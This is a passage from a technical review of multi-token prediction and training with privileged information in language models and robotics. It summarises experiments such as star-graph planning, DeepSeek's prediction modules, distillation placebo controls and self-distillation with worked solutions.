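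The experiments behind the theory have also been hard to scale up. Luo and colleagues found the same gap between fast and slow forgetting in a model trained on English and French. When they fine-tuned it on English alone, it stopped writing French in fewer than 100 steps, while its representation of French deteriorated only later. In code-writing models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, they saw a similar gap only in limited cases.

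Rofin and colleagues' measurement requires training a model twice from the same starting point on the same data in the same order, which takes too much compute for a large model. For Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, they approximated it by deleting one feature at a time from the finished model and comparing the effect on the next token with the effect on the tokens after it. This approximation describes the finished model but can't show how a feature arose during training.

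Using the approximation, Rofin and colleagues found that a linear map trained to predict tokens further ahead relied less on the features that mainly affect later predictions than on those that affect the next token. This was unexpected because, if pre-caching is how a model prepares for the future, the features that mainly affect later predictions should best reveal upcoming tokens. Extra heads that predict future tokens may therefore strengthen different features from the ones a language model already prepares for later use.

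## Models trained with and without discarded prediction heads

Multi-token prediction gives a language model extra heads that predict tokens further ahead. Researchers can isolate the effect of these heads by training two models with the same architecture on the same data, adding the heads to only one, then deleting them after training and comparing the models. They have done this with models from a few million to more than 200 billion parameters.

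### How multi-token prediction works

Suppose a training text reads "The capital of France is Paris", with one token per word. At the word "of", the trunk has processed "The capital of" and produced its activations h. An ordinary model has one head, which predicts "France" from h. Multi-token prediction adds a second head that predicts "is" from the same h, and perhaps a third that predicts "Paris". With k heads, the loss is

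$$L = \frac{L_1 + L_2 + \dots + L_k}{k}, \qquad L_m = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\log p_m(x_{t+m}\mid x_{\le t})$$

Here L_m is the loss of head m, T is the number of positions in the text, x_{t+m} is the token m places ahead, and p_m is the probability that head m assigns to it. With k = 1 this is next-token prediction. With k = 2 the two predictions count equally, as they do at λ = 1 in the combined loss.

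Training uses teacher forcing, which means the model receives the correct preceding text at every position, regardless of what it would have written. The second head still doesn't receive "France", so it must predict from h alone. Its gradient therefore pushes the trunk to encode more about the rest of the sentence than predicting the next word requires.

The parallel heads described here come from *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, 2024). Their 13-billion-parameter model solved 12 per cent more problems on the programming test HumanEval and 17 per cent more on MBPP, another programming test, than a comparable next-token model. Their smallest models did worse with the extra heads than without them.

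The Chinese company DeepSeek changed the design for its model DeepSeek-V3 in late 2024. Its extra module receives the trunk's activations and also the correct next token:

$$p_2(x_{t+2}\mid x_{\le t+1}) = \text{softmax}\big(U\,g(h_t,\,x_{t+1})\big)$$

The function g is a small transformer block, and U turns its output into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In the example, the module predicts "is" from h and the word "France". That word enters the module without passing through the trunk, so the trunk only has to supply the information that "France" does not. More modules can follow, each building on the one before, but DeepSeek-V3 has only one.

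Both designs can generate text with the first head alone, one token at a time, using the same compute as a next-token model of the same size. Any difference between the two models' output must then come from different values in the weights that both architectures include, nearly all of which are in the trunk. In the studies below, the extra heads remain in use until training ends.

### Finding a path through a graph

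*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares the two objectives on a puzzle that looks simple but that models fail to learn with ordinary training. In a star graph, several separate chains of nodes lead away from a start node. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections, along with the start node and the end node of one chain, and has to write out the path between them. Only the first step requires a choice, because every later node has a single outgoing connection.

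With two chains of five nodes, a 16-million-parameter model trained on next-token prediction stayed at 50 per cent accuracy, the same as guessing between the chains, however much data it received. Adding one extra prediction head during training raised accuracy to 100 per cent with 0.5 million examples. Only the first head produced the answers. Each result is an average of three runs.

Bachmann and Nagarajan, who documented this failure of next-token training in 2024, blamed teacher forcing. During training the model sees the correct path so far, so it can predict every node after the first choice by looking up the previous node in the list. They called this the Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic. The shortcut doesn't help with the first choice, and the model never learns to make it.

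Extra heads might help only because they make the shortcut less useful. To test this, Huang and colleagues built a binary tree in which the path branches at every intermediate node, so the previous node never determines the next one. Next-token training now improved with more data and larger models, but multi-token training still did better in most settings, especially when data or parameters were scarce. Blocking the shortcut is therefore only part of the explanation. The largest runs are less informative, because there is a finite number of possible puzzles and a big enough model may memorise them all.

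They also tried two less artificial problems. In Countdown, the model uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target number. In 3-SAT, it sets seven true-or-false variables so that all 45 conditions hold. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Heads in training | Countdown | 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (next-token) | 60.27 | 10.40 |
| 2 | 60.36 | 28.17 |
| 3 | 63.20 | 69.50 |
| 4 | 62.09 | 63.10 |
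| 5 | 62.75 | 82.83 |
| 6 | 63.17 | 82.00 |
| 7 | 64.93 | 87.47 |

It isn't clear why the extra heads help so much on 3-SAT and so little on Countdown. If a 3-SAT answer takes one token per variable, seven heads cover all of it, and the trunk has to compute the full solution before the first token. A Countdown answer is a chain of calculations that is probably too long for the heads to cover. The Countdown model also had 85 million parameters and a million examples, compared with 5.3 million and 50,000 for 3-SAT, so this may be another case of extra heads helping most when resources are scarce. In addition, the Countdown figures are each model's best result during training, while the 3-SAT figures come from the end of training.

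### How the second head changes the trunk

To explain the star-graph result, Huang and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer with two layers on the smallest version of the puzzle, with two chains of three nodes. One of their inputs is

$$3\;\;7\;\;6\;\;0\;\;7\;\;2\;\;3\;\;6\;\;0\;\;3$$

The first eight numbers are the connections 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6. The ninth is the end node, 0, and the tenth is the start node, 3. The correct path is 3, 6, 0, so the model should output 6 next.

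When trained with a second head, the network learned to work backwards from the end node. Layer 1 copies each token to the next position, so the last position receives 0, the end node. Position 4, which holds the 0 in the connection 6→0, receives 6. Layer 2 then matches the 0 copied to the last position with the 0 at position 4 and reads out the 6 that layer 1 put there. It also has to learn to skip the other 0, at position 9. Huang and colleagues call this solution the reverse-reasoning circuit.

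The network can represent the circuit under either objective, and the paper gives explicit weights for it, but the objectives differ in whether gradient descent finds those weights. The second head's target is the token two places ahead, the end node, which in this puzzle is always at position 9, one place before the last. In the simplified model the second head reads the output of layer 1 directly, so its gradient doesn't pass through layer 2. That gradient trains layer 1 to attend one place back, which is the first half of the circuit. Huang and colleagues call this gradient decoupling. It separates training signals by layer, whereas the decomposition by Rofin and colleagues separates them mainly by position.

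Next-token prediction initially pushes layer 1 the wrong way. Layer 2 has learned nothing yet and weighs all positions equally, so layer 1 can raise the probability of the right answer only by looking at places where that answer occurs. Let u_j be 1 if position j holds the answer and 0 otherwise, and let ū be the average of u over the r positions that layer 1 can see. If attention starts out uniform, then raising the attention score for position j changes the probability of the answer at a rate of

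$$\frac{1}{r}\,(u_j - \bar u)$$

Position 9, seen from the last position, holds the end node and never the answer, so its u is 0 and its rate is negative. Positions in the list of connections hold the answer more often than average, so their rate is positive on average. Gradient descent therefore moves layer 1 away from position 9, the one position it needs. The other parts of the gradient are too small to reverse these signs.

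The proof covers far less than the experiments. It assumes that layer 1 is trained first, on the second head's loss alone, and that layer 2 is then trained on the first head's loss with layer 1 frozen. Real multi-token training adds the losses and updates every layer at once. The proof also assumes that the second head reads layer 1 directly, which builds the decoupling into the model. Huang and colleagues based this assumption on the weights that a less restricted network had learned, but in a standard transformer every head reads the top of the trunk. The result against next-token training applies only to the start of training.

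The puzzle in the proof is also easier than it looks, because on a path of three nodes the answer is always the node before the end. The circuit therefore takes a single step back and never uses the start node. The idealised network fails even the easy step, writing 6 again after the first 6 instead of 0, and the gradient that could correct this mistake is vanishingly small.

Huang and colleagues provide better evidence about features from an experiment with a standard transformer. They trained an eight-layer model with 25 million parameters on star graphs with five chains of five nodes. With next-token training, the model reached 97 per cent accuracy on the training puzzles but 20 per cent on new ones, no better than guessing among the five chains. With three prediction heads, it reached 100 per cent on both. When choosing the first step, the next-token model attended mainly to the start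 node, in layers 7 and 8, while the model trained with three prediction heads attended mainly to the end node, in layers 3 and 4.

The two trunks therefore process the same input differently, and their training differed only in the extra heads. Attention maps can't show whether the answers depend on the end node, and Huang and colleagues did not run an erasure test on either model.

### Tasks where extra heads do little or cause harm

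In star-graph tasks, the model receives the whole graph with every question. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025) instead had small transformers memorise one 100-node graph from example paths. A known weakness of next-token training in this setting is that the model often fails to find a path from A to C if the examples contain paths from A to B and from B to C, but none from A to C.

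In a simplified version of their model, the trunk scores each candidate next node k as

$$M(\text{current node},\,k) + V(\text{target},\,k)$$

M stores which nodes are neighbours, and V stores which nodes can reach the target. An extra transfer layer converts these scores into a prediction for the node after next, and in doing so it also learns which nodes are neighbours. Suppose a training path to the target passes through some node two steps ahead, and the transfer layer has learned that k leads to that node. The extra loss then raises V(target, k), even if the path reached that node without passing through k. The trunk therefore learns that k can reach the target, although no example showed it.

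Here the change is visible in the trunk's own weights. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the transfer layer to the true map of neighbours, V averaged 0.63 for routes that appeared in the examples, 0.34 for routes that the model could learn only through the extra loss, and −0.01 for everything else. As a side effect, M acquired weak false neighbours, with an average weight of 0.16, compared with 1.90 for real ones.

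The effect on accuracy depends heavily on the type of head. The next table compares models trained to predict one token at a time with models trained to predict two. The "Seen" column covers pairs of start and target for which the training examples included a route, and the next three columns cover pairs that require increasingly long inferences from such routes. The last two columns give results for Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle, with the smallest and largest training sets.

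| Training | Seen | One step | Two steps | Further | Blocksworld, small | Blocksworld, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 92.58 | 86.57 | 63.80 | 30.76 | 45.62 | 77.94 |
| Parallel head | 92.03 | 85.54 | 66.37 | 36.09 | 42.42 | 76.27 |
| DeepSeek-style module | 93.71 | 88.82 | 67.78 | 31.85 | 51.32 | 80.23 |

The parallel head improved accuracy on hard cases and slightly reduced it on easy ones. Because easy cases were far more common, overall accuracy fell from 89.31 to 88.65 per cent. In Blocksworld, the parallel head did worse than next-token training at all five training-set sizes, while the DeepSeek-style module did better at all five. Zhong and colleagues trace the problem to errors in the trunk's prediction of the next node, which add noise to the prediction after it. DeepSeek's design avoids this by supplying the correct next node. Their version of this design, with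 a deeper transfer layer, reached 85.70 per cent on the largest Blocksworld set.

The effect of predicting a second token also depends on the model's capacity. On a graph of 300 nodes, it lowered accuracy on the two-step cases from 56.16 to 50.13 per cent with 120 activations per token, but raised it from 55.92 to 57.47 per cent with 320. A trunk with too little capacity seems to lose more from the competing objective than it gains, which may also be why Gloeckle and colleagues' smallest models did worse.

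The star-graph result has limits. In *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models on two chains of length six and found that accuracy rose from 45 per cent with next-token training to 66 per cent with one extra head and 98 per cent with three. With chains of length eight, accuracy stayed between 46 and 48 per cent even with four extra heads. Huang and colleagues used shorter chains and more than twice as many examples, so the two studies don't conflict. But a second head doesn't teach planning in general. It may have to predict far enough along the path for its target to be useful.

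### Predicting a summary of the future

A separate head for every future token soon becomes impractical, so Mahajan and colleagues replaced the extra heads with a single one that predicts a summary of later tokens. In the simpler version, the head estimates which tokens in the vocabulary will appear within a certain distance, regardless of order. Models trained this way solved the star graphs of both lengths with 100 per cent accuracy.

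A list of future tokens includes many that nobody could predict. In a test with sequences made of independent parts, the simple summary stopped helping once there were more than six parts. The second version uses a learned summary from a reverse language model, which reads the text from the end towards the beginning. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{next}} + \big\|A(x_{\le t}) - r(x_{\ge t+2})\big\|^2$$

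Here A is the output of the extra head, and r is the reverse model's activations after it has processed all the text from position t + 2 onwards. The reverse model is a teacher with privileged information because it has processed text that the deployed model has not yet generated. Engineers discard the head and the reverse model after training.

Mahajan and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models, each with at most one extra head, on a trillion tokens. The scores below are percentages. For mathematics and programming, a problem counts as solved if any of 16 attempts is correct.

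| Test | Next-token | Parallel head | DeepSeek-style module | Learned summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 71.8 | 73.6 | 61.7 | 76.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder questions) | 53.1 | 55.2 | 42.6 | 55.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.6 | 67.8 | 70.4 | 70.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 34.2 | 30.9 | 33.5 | 35.1 |
| MBPP (programming) | 65.7 | 67.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
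| HumanEval+ (programming) | 47.8 | 54.1 | 52.6 | 54.1 |

The parallel head helped with programming and science questions but did worse than next-token training on both mathematics tests. The DeepSeek-style module lost about ten points on each set of science questions. The learned summary had the best or joint best score on every test except GSM8K, but training the reverse model roughly doubled the computation required, which may explain part of the summary's advantage.

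Some of these gaps may also be due to chance. The standard errors come from three seeds, but most of them are 0.000 on the science questions, which suggests that the test was rerun with each seed but the models were not retrained. At 3 billion parameters the ranking was different. The DeepSeek-style module led on four of the six tests, and the learned summary led only on GSM8K. All four models scored between 25 and 29 per cent on the science questions, close to guessing among four options, so the smaller models' scores are weak evidence about that skill.

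A poorly chosen target can make a model much worse. When the extra head predicted a random token from the next 32 instead of the second one, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on ARC-Easy dropped from 73.6 to 56.4 per cent. These results all measure performance, however. Mahajan and colleagues did not probe the trained trunks, and the scores don't show which features changed.

### Reading future tokens from the trunk

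Lin, Pynadath and Zhang (2026) did probe the trunk in *SEED*, although they developed their extra loss to make models faster. In speculative decoding, a fast component drafts several tokens and the full model checks them all in one pass, which takes less time than generating them one by one. In *SEED*, the drafter is the model's own last two layers. While drafting, they receive only the raw codes of the newest tokens and the full model's stored activations for earlier text. The extra loss trains them to draft well from these inputs, and its gradient flows back through the stored activations, pushing the earlier layers to encode information about upcoming tokens.

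The researchers fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model with 28 layers, on school mathematics problems, one with the extra loss (the SEED model) and one without. They recorded the activations at layer 26 for 20,000 tokens from the test set and trained five linear probes to predict the tokens one to five places ahead. Probes on the SEED model predicted the more distant tokens more accurately than probes on the other model. They ran the same test on programming and science questions. By a measure of overall similarity, the two models' activations differed little in the early and middle layers and most around layer 26, where the drafter begins.

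This is a matched comparison, so the extra loss is the likely cause of the difference. But the probes had almost the same targets as the loss, so they mostly confirm that the training worked. Accuracy on the mathematics problems rose only from 56.3 to 57.1 per cent, or about ten questions out of 1,319. Lin and colleagues attribute this gain to the model planning ahead. Their own tests with different weights for the extra loss make that doubtful:

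| Weight λ of the extra loss | Accuracy on GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|
| none | 56.3 |
| 0.1 | 58.5 |
| 0.5 | 59.1 |
| 1.0 | 57.1 |
| 1.5 | 55.5 |
| 2.0 | 55.1 |

Weighting the extra loss heavily made the model perform worse than leaving it out. Without probes at each weight, nobody can tell whether the models that encoded the most about the future also answered best. The design of the drafter mattered much more. When the drafter had its own copy of the last two layers and no longer shared weights with the main model, accuracy fell from 57.5 to 44.1 per cent, well below ordinary fine-tuning. The extra loss still reached the trunk through the stored activations, but its effect was now harmful.

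An auxiliary loss can also shape features without making a model better at language. In *Revisiting Auxiliary Losses for Conditional Depth Routing*, Lin (2026) froze nearly all of a model with 157.5 million parameters and trained a small controller to decide which tokens should get the full computation in the last four layers and which should get a lighter substitute. One auxiliary loss trained the controller to predict the result of each option. Without this loss, the controller's predictions for the two options became almost identical, less than 0.01 apart. With it, they stayed 0.82 to 0.90 apart even when the targets were shuffled among tokens, so the controller's features could be distinct without being accurate.

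The prediction loss seemed to improve language modelling at first, but only alongside two other auxiliary losses, which scored the benefit of each option. Once Lin removed those two, the controller with the prediction loss reached a language-modelling loss of 5.0597, and a simpler controller without it reached 5.0589. Both did better than any version that kept them. Because the trunk was frozen, the experiment can show effects only on the controller's features, not on a trunk.

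### Released models

The largest matched comparison comes from DeepSeek's 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek trained one pair of 15.7-billion-parameter models on 1.33 trillion tokens and one pair of 228.7-billion-parameter models on 540 billion tokens. Only one model in each pair had the extra prediction module during training. DeepSeek discarded the module before testing, so both models in a pair needed the same compute to run.

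| Test | Smaller pair, without → with | Larger pair, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 20.7 → 26.8 | 44.5 → 53.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 25.4 → 31.4 | 72.3 → 74.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 50.0 → 53.3 | 67.5 → 66.6 |
| Bits per byte on held-out text (lower is better) | 0.729 → 0.729 | 0.658 → 0.657 |

Most scores rose. The biggest gain was on HumanEval, which has only 164 problems, so it amounts to 15 more solved. Any changes the module made to the trunk had almost no effect on the main objective's loss, which measures how well the models predict ordinary text. As in the one-weight example, such changes could persist through much further next-token training, but DeepSeek did not test this.

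The method has since spread. DeepSeek (2026) kept it "without modification" in DeepSeek-V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, explaining that DeepSeek-V3 had already validated it. Huang and colleagues also list Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash among the models trained this way.

Many developers now keep the extra heads after training and use them to draft tokens for speculative decoding. The objective is then no longer strictly training-only, because the deployed model still uses some of the parts it trained. If the full model checks every draft and accepts only tokens it would have chosen itself, the extra heads change the speed of generation but not the text, which still depends on the trunk and the first head. The comparison with a next-token model then remains valid for ordinary generation. However, a developer who relies on the extra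 heads for speed has a reason to keep training them during fine-tuning, and the objective then continues to affect the trunk.

In other cases the extra heads never affect the trunk. Apple's version of multi-token prediction, one of the methods that Lin and colleagues compared with SEED, adds drafting to a finished model and keeps the original weights frozen. A product description that mentions multi-token prediction may therefore refer either to an objective used to train the trunk on trillions of tokens or to an add-on that left the trunk unchanged.

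Even when the heads did shape the trunk, a released model on its own is weak evidence about representations. If a researcher probed DeepSeek-V4 and found that its activations encode tokens far ahead, the cause would be unclear, because next-token training produces some such features anyway. Isolating the extra module's effect would require a model trained the same way without it. DeepSeek-V3 is not a suitable comparison because it had the module too, and DeepSeek-V4 also has a new attention mechanism, new connections between layers and a different optimiser. The smaller pairs of models from 2024 were properly matched, but DeepSeek reported only their test scores.

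## Experiments with information available only in training

The reverse language model of Mahajan and colleagues was a teacher with privileged information, and many other kinds of data can serve as privileged information. Each training example is again a triple, (x, z, y), where z is the privileged information that Vapnik and Izmailov called x\*, and the deployed model has only x. For example, an online shop may want to predict from a customer's profile whether they will buy an item. Its logs also record whether the customer clicked on the item, which is a strong clue, but the deployed model can't use it because the click comes after the prediction.

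Privileged information, z, is well suited to placebo controls because a researcher can replace it with something irrelevant and change nothing else in the procedure. Many of the reported gains remain after the replacement.

### Three ways to use z

In a support vector machine, a number called the slack records how far each training example falls on the wrong side of the boundary's margin. SVM+, the original method of Vapnik and Vashist, computes the slack from z. In the form given by Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, the slack of example i is

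$$\xi_i = \langle w^*, \phi^*(z_i)\rangle + b^*$$

where φ\* turns z into a list of features, and training sets w\* and b\*. If a pathologist's report calls a biopsy image ambiguous, the formula can assign that image a large slack, and the boundary doesn't have to bend to fit it. Slack exists only for training examples, so the formula has no further role once training ends.

Generalized distillation, which Lopez-Paz and colleagues proposed in 2016, carries the idea over to neural networks. A teacher g_t first learns to predict y from x and z. Its predictions become soft labels, s = σ(g_t(x, z)/T), where σ converts scores into probabilities and a higher temperature T makes them more even. The student g, which receives only x, then minimises

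$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(1-\lambda)\,\ell\big(y_i,\sigma(g(x_i))\big)+\lambda\,\ell\big(s_i,\sigma(g(x_i))\big)\Big]$$

Here ℓ is the loss on one example, and λ ranges from 0 (the student learns only from the true labels) to 1 (the student only imitates the teacher). A soft label of 0.6 for "will buy" gives the student more information than a plain yes.

A short calculation shows what to expect from this. Suppose T = 1 and the teacher's probabilities are exactly right. Averaged over all examples with the same x, the soft label is

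$$\mathbb{E}[s\mid x]=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)=p(y\mid x)$$

Ordinary labels have the same average as soft labels, so with unlimited data both lead the student to the same predictions. Soft labels vary less around that average, which can help when examples are scarce. Any advantage from soft labels should therefore shrink as the dataset grows. This calculation covers only the student's predictions, not its features.

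The third method, TRAM (transfer and marginalize), comes from Collier and colleagues (2022) and acts on the trunk directly. One head receives both the trunk's activations and z, and the other receives only the activations. Training first fits the trunk together with the head that receives z. It then freezes the trunk and fits the other head, which is the only one deployed. All the features in the deployed trunk therefore come from training with z, so TRAM depends on the claim that z improves a representation.

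One reason to doubt that claim is that the head receives z directly, so the trunk doesn't need to encode it. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3's trunk doesn't need to supply the next token to a module that already has it. In Caruana's pneumonia network, by contrast, the laboratory results were extra outputs, so the trunk had to encode whatever information the early measurements contained about them.

### The promise of faster learning

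Researchers originally hoped that privileged information would make the error bound shrink as 1/n rather than 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. If a teacher supplied the true slacks, correcting for them would make any problem separable, and the faster rate would apply.

A real teacher can only estimate the slacks. In *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024) explain that the proof then requires the teacher's set of possible functions to have a smaller capacity than the student's, and the teacher's explanations to converge faster than 1/√n. The proof also covers only the kind of function that support vector machines use. For generalized distillation, Lopez-Paz and colleagues argued that soft labels should bring the faster rate because each one contains more information, but this argument assumes most of what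 needs proving. Lambert and colleagues derived a 1/n rate for convolutional networks, assuming that the model's variance can be made arbitrarily small, but left open whether it can.

Provodin and colleagues also worked through a linear case in which distillation does slight harm. Let y = x·w + z·v + noise, with x and z independent, d_x ordinary features, d_z privileged ones and noise variance σ². Leaving out one negligible term, the expected squared error of the student's weights is

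$$\text{ordinary: }\frac{d_x(\sigma^2+\|v\|^2)}{n-d_x-1}\qquad\text{distilled: }\frac{d_x\|v\|^2}{n-d_x-1}+\frac{d_x\sigma^2}{n-d_x-d_z-1}$$

With ten features of each kind, 100 examples, and σ² and ‖v‖² both equal to 1, the errors are 0.225 and 0.239. The teacher must estimate twice as many weights from the same data, and the extra noise passes to the student. This case is unfavourable because x contains no information about z.

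Bokov and colleagues separate two questions that earlier theory ran together: whether z makes the problem easier, and whether a model that lacks z can benefit. For the first they define a quantity that needs only training data. Take a prior π over possible predictors h, let r(h) be the training error of each, and let β be a positive constant that sets how strongly errors count. Then

$$Z=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\pi}\big[e^{-\beta r(h)}\big],\qquad \Delta Z=\log Z^*-\log Z$$

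where Z\* is the same average for predictors that may use z. They prove that ΔZ is positive exactly when the best available error guarantee is tighter with z than without it. That happens when z lowers the training error by more than the cost of the added complexity, divided by β. For illustration, suppose there are two equally likely predictors with training errors of 0.3 and 0.4, and that z lowers the first to 0.1. With β = 10, Z is 0.034, Z\* is 0.193 and ΔZ is about 1.74.

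The second question depends on how a predictor that uses x and z is converted into one that uses x alone, for instance by averaging over the values of z that are likely given x. The theory allows a conversion that discards everything the predictor learned. A positive ΔZ therefore shows only that z could help, and it compares guarantees rather than actual errors. In tests with Gaussian mixtures and Gaussian-process classifiers, ΔZ rose and fell with the real gain as the researchers varied the quality of z. Neither model has a learned trunk, so the tests don't measure the effect on features.

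### What is left when z is a constant

Provodin and colleagues reran the experiments that had made generalized distillation and TRAM look effective. In one of them, x is a list of 50 random numbers, z is the exact distance of x from the boundary between two classes, and y is a noisy class label. The original experiment used 200 examples. The table shows accuracy with larger training sets.

| Training examples | Teacher (x and z) | Distilled student | Ordinary training |
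|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

There is a real lead with 200 examples, but it disappears with 2,000, as the calculation with averaged labels would suggest. The lead also required an almost perfect z.

Another experiment used images of handwritten digits, which the teacher received at 28 by 28 pixels and the student at 7 by 7. The student beat an ordinary model after 50 passes through the data, where the original experiment had stopped, but the gap closed when Provodin and colleagues trained all the models for longer. The student also needed a teacher trained for 50 passes, so the method saved no computation. In a third experiment, on the joints of a robot arm, the student's results improved as the teacher's labels approached zero, which looks more like a pull towards small predictions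 than a transfer of knowledge.

TRAM also failed a placebo control. It was tested on a curve-fitting problem in which 30 per cent of the labels were random numbers between −1 and 1 from a careless annotator, and z marked which labels these were. The head with access to z was meant to absorb the noise and leave the trunk with clean features for sin(2πx). The random labels average zero, so the best prediction from x alone is 0.7·sin(2πx). Both TRAM and ordinary training ended up close to this curve, though TRAM got there sooner. But when Provodin and colleagues gave the extra head zeros in place of z, the results were identical, so the speed came from the two-stage design. Caruana's gains, by contrast, had disappeared when he shuffled the extra targets.

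Finally, they trained small two-layer networks on four real datasets. The scores below for Repeat Buyers and Heart Disease use a ranking measure on which 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The scores for the other two datasets are percentage accuracy.

| Dataset | Ordinary | TRAM | Distilled student | Teacher with z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat Buyers | 63.13 | 62.89 | 62.88 | 73.23 |
| Heart Disease | 61.64 | 61.62 | 61.11 | 67.38 |
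| Hazardous asteroids | 90.28 | 90.26 | 90.29 | 91.35 |
| Smoker or drinker | 69.05 | 66.54 | 69.09 | 73.08 |

The teacher's scores show that z was informative in every case, but the students learned nothing from it. On the last dataset, TRAM was 2.5 points worse than ordinary training. A plausible reason is that z made some features unnecessary during training, so TRAM's trunk never learned them.

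These results are evidence against two popular methods, but they are not conclusive about privileged information in general. The networks were small, and in three of the four datasets z consisted of ordinary features that the researchers had set aside. The researchers measured only scores, so it is unknown whether the trunks of the distilled students differed internally from those of the ordinary models.

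### Students that reconstruct z

A model can also learn to estimate z from x and then use the estimate, which forces its representation to encode whatever x reveals about z. A recent example is *Toward Privileged Foundation Models* (Ding and Akoglu, 2026), which studies models that take a whole table of labelled data as input and predict the labels of new rows. Developers pretrain such models on synthetic tables, so they know how each table was generated, but they normally discard that information. Ding and Akoglu feed it to the model as extra tokens, while another module learns to reconstruct those tokens from the table. During training, the reconstructed tokens gradually replace the originals.

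In a trial on detecting outliers, models with richer z learned faster and reached a lower loss. Several of those models also received z at test time, so their curves are weak evidence about the effect of training-only information. However, the version that had to reconstruct z did about as well, which is evidence of transfer.

Ding and Akoglu also applied linear probes to activations. In a ten-layer model trained with their method, the probes could identify the type of process that generated a table, and the number of clusters in it, at earlier layers than in a model trained without z. The complete method also supplies summary statistics, such as column means, both during and after training, and these may partly explain why the probes succeeded at earlier layers. The results don't contradict Provodin and colleagues, because synthetic tables provide the near-perfect z that they considered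 improbable in practice.

Robotics relies on the same approach. A walking robot cannot measure how slippery the ground is or how much weight it is carrying, but a simulator knows both. Engineers train a teacher in simulation with these quantities as z, then train a student that has only the history of its own sensor readings. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) gives a typical student loss:

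$$L=\|\bar a_t-a_t\|^2+\|\bar l_t-l_t\|^2$$

The first term compares the student's action ā with the teacher's action a. The second compares the student's estimate l̄ with l, the teacher's encoding of z. Unlike in the linear example above, x contains some information about z, so the student can estimate l. For example, friction can be inferred from a foot that slides a little at every step.

*Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020) describes a decoder trained to recover the hidden quantities from a student, and plots its friction estimates as a four-legged robot crossed a wet whiteboard. This is still the most direct evidence that a robot student encodes physical variables it cannot sense. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a loss term trained the student to match the teacher's encoding, and decoding alone cannot show that the robot's gait depends on the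 friction estimate.

Later papers often assume that the student learns an internal representation. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024), a review, describes the student as building an internal representation of the world. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) says that distillation "implicitly trains the student" to recover features related to z, but this is a rationale for the design, not a measurement. *SAC-Loco* (2025) includes a matched comparison in which robots trained directly on the student's inputs, without a teacher, failed more often, tracked the target velocity worse and used more power. These are again measures of performance rather than of internal representations, but the effects are large, and the advantage of training with a teacher has held up in this field for years.

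One result suggests that the acquired features may be fragile. In *Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics for Precision Footholds* (2026), a student with a depth camera inherited two modules that estimate the robot's dynamics, and the engineers froze both to preserve what the modules had learned under the teacher. When training was allowed to update these modules along with the new vision parts, distillation failed.

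### A teacher that has seen the solution

In language models, the most active line of work since early 2026 is on-policy self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself. The student reads a mathematics problem and writes a response. A frozen copy of the starting model receives the same problem along with a worked solution, then goes through the student's response token by token. It writes nothing itself. At each position it gives probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them:

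$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|\hat y|}\sum_{t}D\big(p_T(\cdot\mid x,z,\hat y_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_S(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here ŷ is the student's response, z is the solution, and D measures how far the student's distribution p_S is from the teacher's distribution p_T. The usual explanation for the resulting gains is that the teacher evaluates each step better when it is given the solution.

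In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation with a placebo. They gave the teacher a worked solution to a *different* problem and told it that this solution was not a hint for the current problem. These are Qwen3-8B's average accuracies, in per cent, on three sets of competition problems.

| Test | Base model | Right solution | Solution to another problem |
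|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 28.47 | 45.00 | 55.83 |
| AIME 2025 | 20.97 | 32.15 | 42.85 |
| HMMT 2025 | 11.81 | 16.18 | 25.56 |

The placebo beat the real solution by about ten points on each test. With models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, the two had mostly similar scores, and both beat the base model. Ichihara and colleagues then used the 4-billion-parameter model to find out which kinds of context work, measuring its scores on AIME 2024.

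| What the teacher sees besides the problem | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| (base model, no training) | 23.19 |
| Nothing | 1.18 |
| The right answer without working | 18.68 |
| The right solution | 30.76 |
| Solutions to other mathematics problems | 31.53 |
| One algebra solution, the same every time | 35.83 |
| That solution with an error that changes its answer | 36.04 |
| A worked example of 1 + 1 | 5.21 |
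| Solutions to physics problems | 18.68 |

Showing the teacher a wrong solution to an unrelated problem worked as well as showing it anything else, so the gain in this experiment cannot come from knowledge of the answer. Physics solutions, however, left the model worse than before, although those runs also produced many badly formatted answers, and the physics examples differed from the mathematical ones in more than subject. The likely explanation is that a substantial piece of worked mathematics changes how the teacher continues a text, and the student learns to write the same way.

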